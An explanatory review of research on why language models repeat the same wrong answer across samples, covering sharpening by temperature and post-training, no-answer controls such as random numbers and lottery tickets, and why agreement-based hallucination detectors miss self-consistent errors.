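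The proofs concern kernel regression, a method that predicts the answer at a new point from the answers at similar training points. Wang and colleagues considered three versions of it:

- With a penalty on complexity, the learner's output approaches the average answer everywhere. It is confident about unseen points in the correlation regions and unsure even about training points in the noisy region.
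- If similarity extends only a tiny distance around each training point, the learner works like a lookup table. It outputs 0 for nearly every new point, which makes hallucinations easy to detect, but it has learned nothing general.
- Under certain technical conditions, the learner can fit every training point exactly and still predict new points well. It then remembers the coin flips, but its confidence on unseen points in the correlation regions approaches 0.98 as the training set grows, so any threshold below 0.98 lets those guesses through.

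The third case is the closest to a language model, which also has to memorise arbitrary facts and learn general patterns. The argument extends to very wide neural networks to the extent that kernel regression describes them. In a small network trained on the same kind of data, confidence became a worse detector as the correlation regions grew.

The theorem is narrower than its wording about hallucinations suggests. The confident guesses that escape detection are right 99% of the time, so the model's confidence is justified on average. But the detector can't separate these correct defaults from memorised answers, or pick out the 1% that are wrong. The theorem also assumes that a single number serves as both prediction and confidence, so it does not rule out a language model having a separate signal of whether it has seen a name before. However, a detector that only compares sampled answers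 would miss any such signal that did not affect the answers.

### Does co-occurrence measure a prior or a well-known fact?

Wang and colleagues could not set ρ for real facts, so they used co-occurrence in Wikipedia as a substitute. They ran each question from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ten times on large models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They measured how often the people, organisations and other entities in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the most common answer. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of articles that mention both entities divided by the number that mention at least one. They sorted the questions into five groups by this score.

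The agreement rate and the models' confidence ratings for their answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, both rose with co-occurrence. For two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers also tested detectors based on token probabilities and internal activity. These became less accurate as co-occurrence increased, and most did little better than chance in the highest group.

Wang and colleagues interpret co-occurrence as a sign of a strong prior, but entities that often appear together may also have a well-documented connection that the model has learned. Suppose 12 articles mention a band, 10 mention its only album, and 9 mention both. Thirteen articles mention at least one of them, so the similarity is 9/13, or 0.69. That is very high, and a model that repeatedly names the album may well know it. By contrast, if 20 articles mention a scientist and all of them also mention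 a society that appears in 10,000 articles, the similarity is only 0.002. The group with the highest similarity could therefore contain many specific facts that are easy to know, and agreement would rise with co-occurrence even in a model without misleading priors.

The fall in detector accuracy is better evidence for this interpretation because it suggests that the wrong answers in the top group looked much like the right ones, which strong associations would explain. But the groups may also differ in the kinds of questions they contain and in how many answers were right, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a prior.

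One wrong answer shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. The model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The researchers note that the phrase "computer scientist" has a similarity of 0.0785 with the Association and only 0.0099 with the Academy, so the model may have given the usual society for her profession. But Adve's name is also more strongly linked to the Association (0.0006) than to the Academy (0.0002), so the model may instead have used information about her that did not answer the question.

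The experiment with invented people is therefore the stronger evidence that correlations cause confident defaults, because it changed the correlation without changing familiarity. The SimpleQA results are what we would expect if the same thing happens in large models, but better-known facts could explain much of the rise in agreement. Comparing only wrong answers or swapping surnames in the questions would help separate these two explanations.

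### How temperature concentrates a guess

A guess can also become more concentrated after the model has formed it. Suppose a model has no information about where a certain chemist was born, and its prior gives Leeds 40%, York 30%, Hull 20% and Bath 10%. If each name is one token long, a temperature of *T* raises these probabilities to the power 1/*T* before rescaling them, with these results:

| Temperature | Leeds | York | Hull | Bath | Chance that ten samples all match |
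|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 57% |

The common temperature setting of 0.5 doesn't produce unanimous answers when the prior is this spread out. It has a much greater effect when the prior already favours one answer. If a model assigns one city a probability of 0.90 based on a surname and splits the rest evenly among 99 others, ten samples will all match 35% of the time at temperature 1, but 99.9% of the time at 0.5.

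When an answer spans several tokens, lowering the temperature can change which default answer is most likely, as well as how often it appears. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature at each token is not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose a model gives Leeds 40%, New York 30% and New Delhi 30%, and produces "New" as a separate token. The first token is then "New" 60% of the time and "Leeds" 40%. At temperature 0.5 these become 69% and 31%, and the 69% splits evenly between New York and New Delhi. Leeds was the most likely answer, but its 31% now puts it behind the other two, which have 35% each.

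### How post-training concentrates a guess

Post-training can have a similar effect, and the user can't switch it off. Many developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and train the model to produce the preferred kind. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) argues that people tend to prefer familiar, typical text, and that this preference makes a model's output less varied.

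One study models a rater's score as the true quality of a response plus α times the logarithm of the response's probability under the base model (the model before post-training). A positive α means that raters favour responses that are more probable under the base model. Using 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, the study estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

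Preference training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. When several responses are equally good, the distribution that best balances the score against this penalty is

p_tuned(*y*) ∝ p_base(*y*)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

*Verbalized Sampling* compares raising the prior to the power γ to changing the temperature. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and a 40/30/20/10 prior becomes 53/30/13/3 even when the user samples at temperature 1. Unlike temperature, the power applies to whole answers, so it preserves their ranking.

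The derivation fits jokes and stories better than facts, since a person has only one correct birthplace and a rater should prefer it. But when the rater doesn't know the answer either, several birthplaces may look equally good, and the rater could choose one because it is typical. Zhang and colleagues did not test that case.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give a clear example of concentration in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right proportions. The model evidently used the stated probabilities, but when sampling it gave only the more likely answer.

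For some target distributions, the top answer was more than a million times as probable as the next. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allowed at most 2.

Jang and colleagues tested whether post-training was responsible by comparing base and tuned versions of three small open models on five target distributions. They measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions match exactly and 1 when they don't overlap. The base models' error averaged about 0.20, and the tuned models' averaged between 0.34 and 0.54. Further pretraining Qwen2.5 on non-instruction text did not increase its error, so more training alone was not the cause.

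They also added the changes from post-training to two base models in steps. As they added more, the average probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.40 to 0.55 in one model and from 0.59 to 0.95 in the other. An answer with probability 0.59 will appear in all ten samples about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 60% for an answer with probability 0.95.

The closest evidence on factual questions comes from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), which sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped the answers by the letter pairs they shared. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of the questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the tuned version. However, shared letter pairs are only a rough guide to meaning, so a base model that phrases one answer in many ways would seem more varied than it is.

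Other models changed much less. The rate was 5.5% for the tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5% for Tulu 3, another open model. The effect of post-training on agreement therefore varies by model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the data they should match.

### Where the narrowing begins

Researchers disagree about which stage of training causes the narrowing. Liu tested one model before and after supervised fine-tuning, where it imitates example answers, and again after training on preferences. The number of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from zero to three (1.5%) after fine-tuning, then to eight (4%) after preference training. Liu attributes the effect to preference training, though these counts are small.

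*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared several versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on 15 tasks. It measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between 16 outputs. A version that learned to reason step by step from the outputs of two other models lost 62% of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning and only 4% in preference training. A version trained on broader data lost 38% and 23% in those stages. Both ended with little more than a third of the base model's diversity, while versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. These differences suggest that how much diversity a model loses in a training stage depends heavily on the data used in that stage.

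Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the written reasoning in the first version. Its accuracy fell on many tasks, but its final answers hardly became more varied. The narrowing was evidently in the trained model rather than caused by the reasoning text.

Some of the diversity lost in post-training consisted of errors. On grade-school maths problems, the base model got 56% of single attempts right and the reasoning version got 93%, so the reasoning version's answers should agree more often. Among correct outputs alone, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on a set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Greater agreement after post-training can therefore reflect greater ability, a narrower choice among acceptable outputs, or both.

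Base models can also have strong defaults that ordinary prompts don't bring out. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to complete metaphors about time. With a plain prompt, the model compared time to various things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with a cheerful phrase typical of a chatbot, 87% of the completions compared time to a river.

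Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the same base model on a small set of instructions that included one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. The tuned model still preferred to compare time to a river, and it took five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to change that. Fine-tuning strengthened existing preferences much more easily than it introduced new ones. But for some topics the favourite changed between the base and tuned versions, so post-training did more than raise the original probabilities to a power. Metaphors have no correct answer, and the study covered only five topics, so factual defaults may behave differently.

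### What sharpening does to the evidence

Sharpening can raise agreement on guesses more than on facts, which is a problem for a detector that relies on agreement. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to a stored fact and 10% to one wrong answer. On a question it can't answer, it gives 60% to a default answer suggested by a surname and 10% to each of four others. The table shows how often ten samples would all match if post-training, temperature or both raised these probabilities to a higher power.

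| Power | Stored fact | Default answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.6% | 58 |
| 2 | 88% | 35% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 97% | 1.03 |

The last column is the factor by which ten matching answers multiply the odds that the model knows the fact. Without sharpening, ten matching answers are uncommon but are strong evidence of knowledge. At a power of 4, which a γ of 2 and a temperature of 0.5 would produce for one-token answers, almost every question gets ten matching answers. They would then raise a 50% probability that the model knows the fact to only 50.7%.

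## What do models agree on when there is nothing to know?

How strongly unanimous answers indicate knowledge depends on *b*, the rate at which a model gives unanimous answers when it lacks the fact. A no-answer control measures agreement without knowledge by using a question that has no true answer. If the samples still agree, the cause must be something other than knowledge, such as a learned prior, a cue in the prompt or the sampling settings. Researchers have tried this with random numbers, lottery tickets, invented concepts and strings of random characters.

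### Random numbers

A request for a random number between 1 and 30 has 30 equally good answers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used such requests to compare base models with their tuned versions. Earlier studies had estimated models' preferences by sampling, but Ansari calculated the probability of each number directly from the token probabilities:

P(*n*) = Σ P(spelling of *n*) × P(the reply ends there)

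The sum covers the number written with and without a leading space. The second factor is needed because a reply that begins with 1 may turn out to be 17. Dividing by the total for all valid numbers gives a distribution over the 30 possible answers. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 samples from one small model at temperature 0.7. The most common number made up 58.7% of the valid replies, compared with 57.9% in the calculation.

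The main comparison covered 15 pairs of open models with up to 8 billion parameters, at temperature 1. Ansari measured each distribution's total variation distance from an even spread, which reaches 0.967 when a model puts all its probability on one of the 30 numbers. Every tuned model scored higher than its base model. The smallest increase was from 0.145 to 0.260, in SmolLM2-1.7B. The largest was from 0.135 to 0.966, in Gemma 3 4B.

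Here are the probabilities of the number 17 in six of the pairs, with the chance that ten samples from the tuned model would all be 17:

| Model | Probability of 17, base | Probability of 17, tuned | Ten samples all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.1% | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.9% | 98.0% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.9% | 95.7% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3% | 40.7% | 0.01% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.8% | 19.0% | under 0.01% |
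| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.8% | 0.04% | under 0.01% |

Qwen3 1.7B was as certain as the other models at the top of the table, but it chose a different number, 15, with a probability of 99.3%. Five of the 15 tuned models, all from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, gave a single number a probability above 95%. An agreement check would rate their answers as highly as a memorised fact, but it would correctly suggest that OLMo 2 7B was choosing arbitrarily. So even for one simple question, *b* can be close to 1 in one model and close to 0 in another, and a value measured on one model may be useless for another.

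Ansari began the tuned models' replies with "Answer:" so that a number had to follow. This made little difference to Gemma 3 4B, which gave 17 a probability of 0.997 without this prefix. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, but at temperature 1 this typically added only 0.035 to the distance from an even spread, so the sampling software was not responsible for the uneven answers either. Ansari switched off the written reasoning in the Qwen3 models, so they may behave differently in normal use.

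The most common number differed between the base and tuned models in 12 of the 15 pairs, so tuning seems to have done more than strengthen existing tendencies. Before tuning, Gemma 3 4B gave 5 most often, and Qwen3 1.7B gave 17, which it almost never gave afterward. Some of the change may come from the prompts, since the base models received two worked examples and the tuned models received an instruction. Still, a base model's most common answer looks like a poor guide to that of its tuned version.

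When the range was small, different models often favoured the same number. Between 1 and 10, the most likely number was 7 in 28 of 33 cases. Most tuned models count as two cases, one with the "Answer:" opening and one without. Between 1 and 100, the most common top choice was 42, but in only 13 of 33 cases. People also favour 7. In older surveys that Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people picked it as a number from 0 to 9. Their answers still varied far more than those of a model that gives one number 99% of the time.

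Models may repeat themselves more or less on facts they don't know than on requests for a random number. A question about a birthplace doesn't encourage variety the way the word "random" does, which suggests more repetition on facts. But 17 is always an acceptable random number, so training may never have discouraged it, whereas training does discourage false birthplaces and may reward a model for admitting ignorance. Ansari's results show that a tuned model can be almost certain of an answer with no information behind it, but they don't measure how often this happens on factual questions.

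### Lottery tickets

Ansari's method needs full access to a model's probabilities, which the leading commercial systems don't offer. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, sampled six such systems instead. On 1 September 2026, each system received 200 requests for six different numbers from 1 to 49, with four wordings used 50 times each. Every request started a new conversation with the provider's default settings.

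There are almost 14 million possible tickets, ignoring the order of the numbers. With fair draws, the chance of seeing any ticket twice in 200 would be about 1 in 700. The systems did this instead:

| System | Different tickets | Share of most common ticket, all wordings | Share of most common ticket, single wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 30 | 68.0% | 42–82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 50.5% | 44–96% |
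| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 36 | 38.0% | 46–64% |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 26.6% | 38–66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 | 26.0% | 26–36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 93 | 22.5% | 8–72% |

GPT-5.6 Luna gave the ticket 7, 14, 22, 31, 38, 46 in 101 of its 200 answers. The lowest number on every system's most frequent ticket was 7, and Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5 had the same most frequent ticket. Żatuchin also measured how evenly each system used the individual numbers. The measure equals 49 if a system uses all the numbers equally and 6 if it always returns the same ticket. The six systems scored between 9.9 and 18.0, while 95% of simulated samples of fair draws, each the same size as a system's sample, scored above 46.

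The answers depended strongly on the wording of the request. With two of the four wordings, GPT-5.6 Luna gave one ticket 96% of the time, enough for ten samples to all match in about two cases out of three. Grok 4.5's top ticket made up 8% of its answers to one wording but 72% when the prompt mentioned the lottery. For Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Large, the top ticket's share across all wordings is lower than the top share for any single wording, so their most common ticket must have changed with the wording. A detector that repeats one question word for word would measure the higher single-wording shares.

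These results also suggest that agreement on a detailed answer is weaker evidence of knowledge than it may seem. Random guesses at a full date of birth would rarely coincide, but ten samples from a model could all give the same date even if the model doesn't know it. The samples are independent draws from the same distribution, which may already give one date a high probability. A lottery ticket is far more specific than a date, and several systems still repeated one in most of their answers to a given wording.

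Żatuchin did not establish why the tickets repeated. Providers sometimes store replies and return them when the same prompt arrives again, and the study did not check for this. A cache that kept one reply per prompt can't be the whole explanation, because every system gave at least two different tickets in response to every wording, but partial caching could still have inflated the shares. Sonar also searches the web by default, so its answers may come from a different source than the others. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of brand visibility in AI answers, and so has a commercial interest in studies of repeated queries, although the raw answers and code are public.

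### Round figures

Tuned models seem to avoid certain numbers when choosing at random. In the range from 1 to 100, Ansari's base models typically gave multiples of 10 about 92% of the probability they would have under an even spread, while the tuned models gave them almost none. For other multiples of 5, the figure was 110% in the base models and 16% in the tuned models. The tuned models also avoided the two ends of the range, which the base models already gave less than half as often as the numbers in between.

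Ansari notes that the human studies cited in the paper do not mention an aversion to round numbers. But *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), an earlier study of models as random number generators, cites a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100, perhaps because they don't look random. Ansari raises the possibility, but did not test it, that tuned models have learned which numbers people think look random.

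When models choose an amount rather than a random number, they do the opposite and favor round numbers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined investment advice in which models divided a portfolio into percentages. Without web search, 89–100% of the percentages were multiples of 5, though the prompt did not ask for round figures and only 21 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 are multiples of 5. Web search reduced the share to 63–69% in the GPT-5.4 family, but only from 100% to 96% in GPT-4o. Models may round less when they have more specific information, or they may just have copied less rounded figures from the search results.

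Models also tend to give round numbers when they state how confident they are. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) had six models answer questions about exam subjects, maths and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78–92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and got 79% of those right. The ratings were still somewhat informative, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88.

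Dai and Wang tested how strong the habit was by changing the scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, 58–68% of the ratings were still multiples of 5, though only 19% of the available numbers are. One model gave 21% of its ratings well outside the scale. The preference also did not depend on greedy decoding, which the main experiments used. At temperature 1, GPT-5.2 still chose multiples of 5 for 88% of its ratings on the exam questions, on the usual scale.

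This agreement is across many different questions, not samples of the same question. It is still typical of a default, because the answer often stays the same when the case changes.

The habit probably comes from how people write. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews linguistic research on why speakers round numbers. They often do it because the exact value doesn't matter, as when they say 50 instead of 47. They also round when they don't know the exact value, because a round number commits them to less. Listeners usually take 50 as approximate but 52 as precise, so 52 can mislead them if the speaker was only guessing. Written text should therefore contain many round figures where the writer lacked an exact one, and a model that learns to continue such text could easily pick up the same habit.

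If models also round factual quantities, rounding alone could make a rough estimate look like a known fact. Suppose a model can only place a river's length between 460 and 540 km. If it answers to the nearest 10 km, its samples can take nine different values, and a detector may report high uncertainty. If it has the same information but answers to the nearest 100 km, every sample will be 500 and the semantic entropy will be zero. The studies above do not show how often this happens with populations, distances or dates, because they tested portfolio shares and confidence ratings, which a model could not have memorised as facts.

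### Small digits

Models also have a bias towards certain digits. In many real collections of numbers, the first digit follows Benford's law:

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, 1 is the first digit about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in a large public training corpus. They then gave six open models seven kinds of maths problem, chosen so that all ten digits appeared equally often in the correct answers. The models produced too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, for example, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%.

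The bias was stronger in the models' wrong answers. Shao and colleagues found the first incorrect digit in each one, and the distribution of these digits was close to Benford's law. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a list, 8.26, but used the one before it, 1.81. It handled a similar list ending in 1.05 correctly.

To test whether the bias caused mistakes, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons (small units within the network) that most strongly favoured the digit 1. The models then produced fewer 1s, and between 0.2% and 5% of all answers changed from wrong to right, depending on the model and the task. They interpret these corrections as evidence that digit bias causes some errors. But overall accuracy moved by no more than 1.4 percentage points in either direction, so switching off the neurons must also have made many right answers wrong. They do not claim to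 have shown that digit frequencies in the training text cause the bias. The models in this experiment had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Digit bias alone is too weak to produce unanimous answers. If a model started its answers with 1 only 30% of the time, ten samples would all start with 1 about six times in a million. The bias can influence which wrong number a model gives, but a model that gives the same wrong number ten times must have a much stronger preference for that number, caused by something other than digit bias.

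### What varied estimates still contain

A model whose numerical answers disagree may still have relevant information. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models from 2023 and 2024 to estimate how many marbles, sweets or coins would fill various containers. They drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, with written reasoning, and compared the median, the most common answer and the greedy answer as final estimates. They measured error as the distance from the true number divided by the true number.

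The median had the lowest average error in all ten models. With Llama 3.1 70B, its error was 0.49, compared with 1.07 for the most common answer and 6.55 for the greedy one. With GPT-4, the three errors were much closer, at 1.00, 1.07 and 1.04. An error of 0.49 still means missing the true number by about half, but the median of a group of people did no better, at 0.57.

Taking the median can help. Suppose seven samples give 100, 100, 130, 150, 160, 180 and 210. A vote would choose 100, which may be the most common answer only because it is a round number. The median is 150, and it depends on where all seven estimates fall. A detector that treats every different number as a different meaning would measure only 29% agreement, even though the estimates all lie within about a factor of two.

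Chuang and colleagues also asked about events after most of the models' training data ended, including the share of the vote that Kamala Harris would win in each US state in 2024. The models could not have memorised these results, but the median of five samples was still more accurate than the most common answer among 30. The models could draw on information about each state, such as its past elections. A model can therefore know something relevant to a question even when it cannot have stored the answer, so a no-answer control has to exclude this kind of indirect information too.

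The benefit may not carry over to several estimates within one reply. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that asking models to attach weights to their estimates increased average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points, compared with asking for the estimates alone. Estimates in one reply are not independent samples, because the model conditions each one on those before it.

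### Invented concepts and stock plots

Models can also agree about things that do not exist. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models, the newest from mid-2024, write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion. One question was about the sacred texts of the "Zorban faith". The model that wrote each question also marked one of its four options as correct. The researchers then shuffled the options and gave each question to all 13 models in new conversations.

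They produced the questions in two ways. For a direct question, the model invented a concept and asked about it. For a context question, it first wrote a paragraph explaining the concept and then wrote a question that the paragraph would answer. The answering models received the question without the paragraph.

The models matched the intended answer on 54% of the direct questions and 86% of the context questions, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. These figures leave out refusals, which were common in some models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered only 44% of the direct questions but 87% of the context questions.

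There was no fact to recall, so the models must have found clues in the questions themselves. Zhou and colleagues examined several:

- **Length.** In context questions from most of the models, the intended answer was the longest option more than half the time. In direct questions, length was only a weak guide.
- **Probability.** Four open models scored each option as a reply to the question, without seeing the other options. Choosing the most probable one worked for about a third of the direct questions and roughly half of the context questions.
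- **Wording and tone.** Sometimes only one option repeated an invented term from the question, such as "Flibulation", or one option stood out as more negative than the rest.
- **Order.** Restoring the original order of the options raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points when a model answered its own direct questions.

No single clue could explain the results. Three of the researchers also tried to guess the answers to 340 questions and did much worse than the models. The models may have combined many weak clues, including some that people don't notice. A model writing a test question has to produce one option that seems to fit and three that fit less well. Another model with similar training may pick the same option as the best fit.

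Models seem to agree more when the text is longer. When a model wrote five questions in a row, the later ones were easier for the other models to answer, and longer questions were also easier than short ones. These are only correlations, but they fit the large difference between direct and context questions.

This agreement seems to have a different source from the agreement on random numbers. Older models with up to 20 billion parameters did little better than chance. But the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the tuned versions, so post-training was not necessary for the agreement. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it comes from newer pretraining data, but they could not check because many developers do not publish their data.

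A further experiment used fiction instead of invented knowledge. Models wrote a question about one detail of an imaginary story, on a theme such as friendship or an ancient empire, without writing the story itself. One question was what message Sarah found hidden in an antique locket. The options were map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code (the intended answer) and a heartfelt apology note. Models again picked the intended answer 54% of the time. When the question-writing model wrote out the story first, the figure rose only to 58%.

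The models have evidently learned similar patterns for what happens in stories, much as the model that Fortier and colleagues tested kept comparing time to a river. A stock plot detail can be a default answer, just as a typical birthplace can. But it is not a factual error for a story to include a secret code in a locket, so agreement about plots is not by itself a sign that a model will invent facts.

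Some models also identified the concepts as fictional but did not apply this when answering questions about them. When shown a context paragraph and asked whether it described a real concept, they often answered no. They were much less likely to choose an added fifth option stating that the question had no answer because the concept did not exist. A forced-choice test can therefore create agreement that would disappear if the model had a better way to express doubt.

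If models can find the intended answer to a question about nothing, they may also find the right answer to a real multiple-choice question without knowing the fact, and different models may do so for the same reasons. An open question such as "Where was she born?" has no options to compare, so it lacks the clues that comparing them provides. The study also took only one greedy answer from each model, so it measured agreement between models rather than how often one model repeats itself.

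### Random strings

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, a study of whether polling models improves accuracy, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used prompts without even an invented concept. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and showed each string to several models, followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. The four options had no meanings attached, so no choice could be right or wrong.

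They compared the models' choices using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of strings for which two models chose the same letter, and *p*ₑ is the share we would expect from how often each model uses each letter. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. The correlation was as high as 0.35 between some models and lower between others, and this pattern was similar at temperatures 0 and 1.

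Because κ allows for chance, it excludes agreement that comes only from a shared preference for one letter. Suppose two models each choose B for 70% of the strings and each of the other letters for 10%, regardless of the string. They will agree 52% of the time, but κ will be 0, because their preference for B fully explains the agreement. Two models that use all four letters equally often and have a κ of 0.35 will agree 51% of the time, but they reach that rate only because they respond to the strings in similar ways. The agreement in the control therefore reflects more than a shared favourite letter.

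Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the models share inductive biases, meaning tendencies that come from their design and training rather than from facts they have learned. The result shows that models can agree without any shared knowledge of the answer. But a simpler explanation may be that the models copy a letter from the string. If each character is equally likely to be any of the 94 printable keyboard symbols, about 75% of the strings contain a capital A, B, C or D, and about 94% contain at least one of those letters in upper or lower case. The example in the paper contains a lower-case "d" three times. Two models that both tend to repeat such a letter would produce correlated choices, even if they had little else in common. Repeating the test with strings without these letters would show how much of the correlation remains.

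Copying of this kind would not help a model name a birthplace, so the correlation of 0.35 on random strings can't be applied to factual questions. The experiment also compared different models, so κ does not measure how often one model would choose the same letter in ten samples for the same string. The experiment does show that separate models' guesses can fail to be independent even when the models have no relevant fact in common.

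## How often is a repeated answer wrong, and do detectors catch it?

Most questions people ask a model have answers, so researchers can count the wrong answers that a model repeats every time and check whether detectors flag them. Tan and colleagues did both for self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats in all 15 further samples. They call all other errors inconsistent (or, more plainly, scattered).

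### Repeated errors persist as models grow

The tests covered five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Another model judged whether each answer was correct, and a manual check of 300 judgements found one mistake. Scattered errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

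Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. Suppose a small model makes 300 scattered and 100 self-consistent errors on 1,000 questions, while a large one makes 100 of each. The large model is wrong half as often, but 50% of its errors are self-consistent, compared with 25% for the small model.

The large and small models may repeat different errors even though they repeat a similar number. The large model may have learned some facts that the small one repeatedly got wrong, but settled on one wrong answer to other questions where the small one's answers varied. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for today's leading systems.

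Estimates of how often models repeat errors depend heavily on how repetition is defined. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sampled only three answers per question and counted an error as repeated if at least two were similar. By that measure, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B repeated 59–77% of their errors, depending on the questions.

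These figures conflict less than they seem to. If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise never repeats itself, at least two of three samples will match 65% of the time, but all 15 of 15 samples will match less than 0.1% of the time.

Darshan and colleagues also found that one model can repeat the same error on a question where another model's errors vary. They compared LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, two diffusion models, which produce text by gradually filling in blanks instead of writing one token at a time. Both models got the same 347 questions wrong. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. Both models repeated their errors on 67. Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as on how hard or misleading the question is.

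### Detectors do worse on repeated errors

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and collection of questions, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors were all scattered. Both sets had the same number of errors, mixed with the same number of correct answers. The table shows each detector's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ and its average over four models and two collections of questions.

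| Detector | Llama, scattered errors | Llama, self-consistent errors | Average, scattered errors | Average, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Self-assessment | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, trained on the same collection | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, trained on the other collection | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

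Token probability here is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For self-assessment, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

The fall in semantic entropy from 0.88 to 0.46 is dramatic but partly built in, because the researchers chose these errors for having no spread. If every error has an entropy of zero, no correct answer can have a lower one, so the detector can at best produce ties. A tie counts as half in the AUROC, which gives

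AUROC = *q*/2

where *q* is the share of correct answers that also have zero entropy. Even if the model is unanimous on every correct answer, the score can't exceed 0.5. Two of the eight scores were slightly higher than that, probably because the researchers calculated entropy from ten samples, not the 15 they used to select the errors.

The drop in the other detectors is more informative. Token probability is still related to how the errors were selected, since an answer that appears in all 15 samples must be fairly probable. But self-assessment and probes also weakened, even though they don't measure repetition directly. The probes had equally many errors to learn from in both sets, so a shortage of examples can't explain their decline. Self-consistent errors look more like correct answers even in the model's internal activity. The resemblance is only partial, since an average of 0.81 is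 still far better than guessing. The researchers improved the scores further by adding a probe on a second model.

In practice, both kinds of error occur together, and a detector's AUROC is the average of its scores on the two kinds, weighted by how common each is. For semantic entropy on Llama, this gives 0.78 if 25% of the errors are self-consistent and 0.67 if 50% are. If the shares changed as in the example above, a detector based on agreement would score lower as the model improved.

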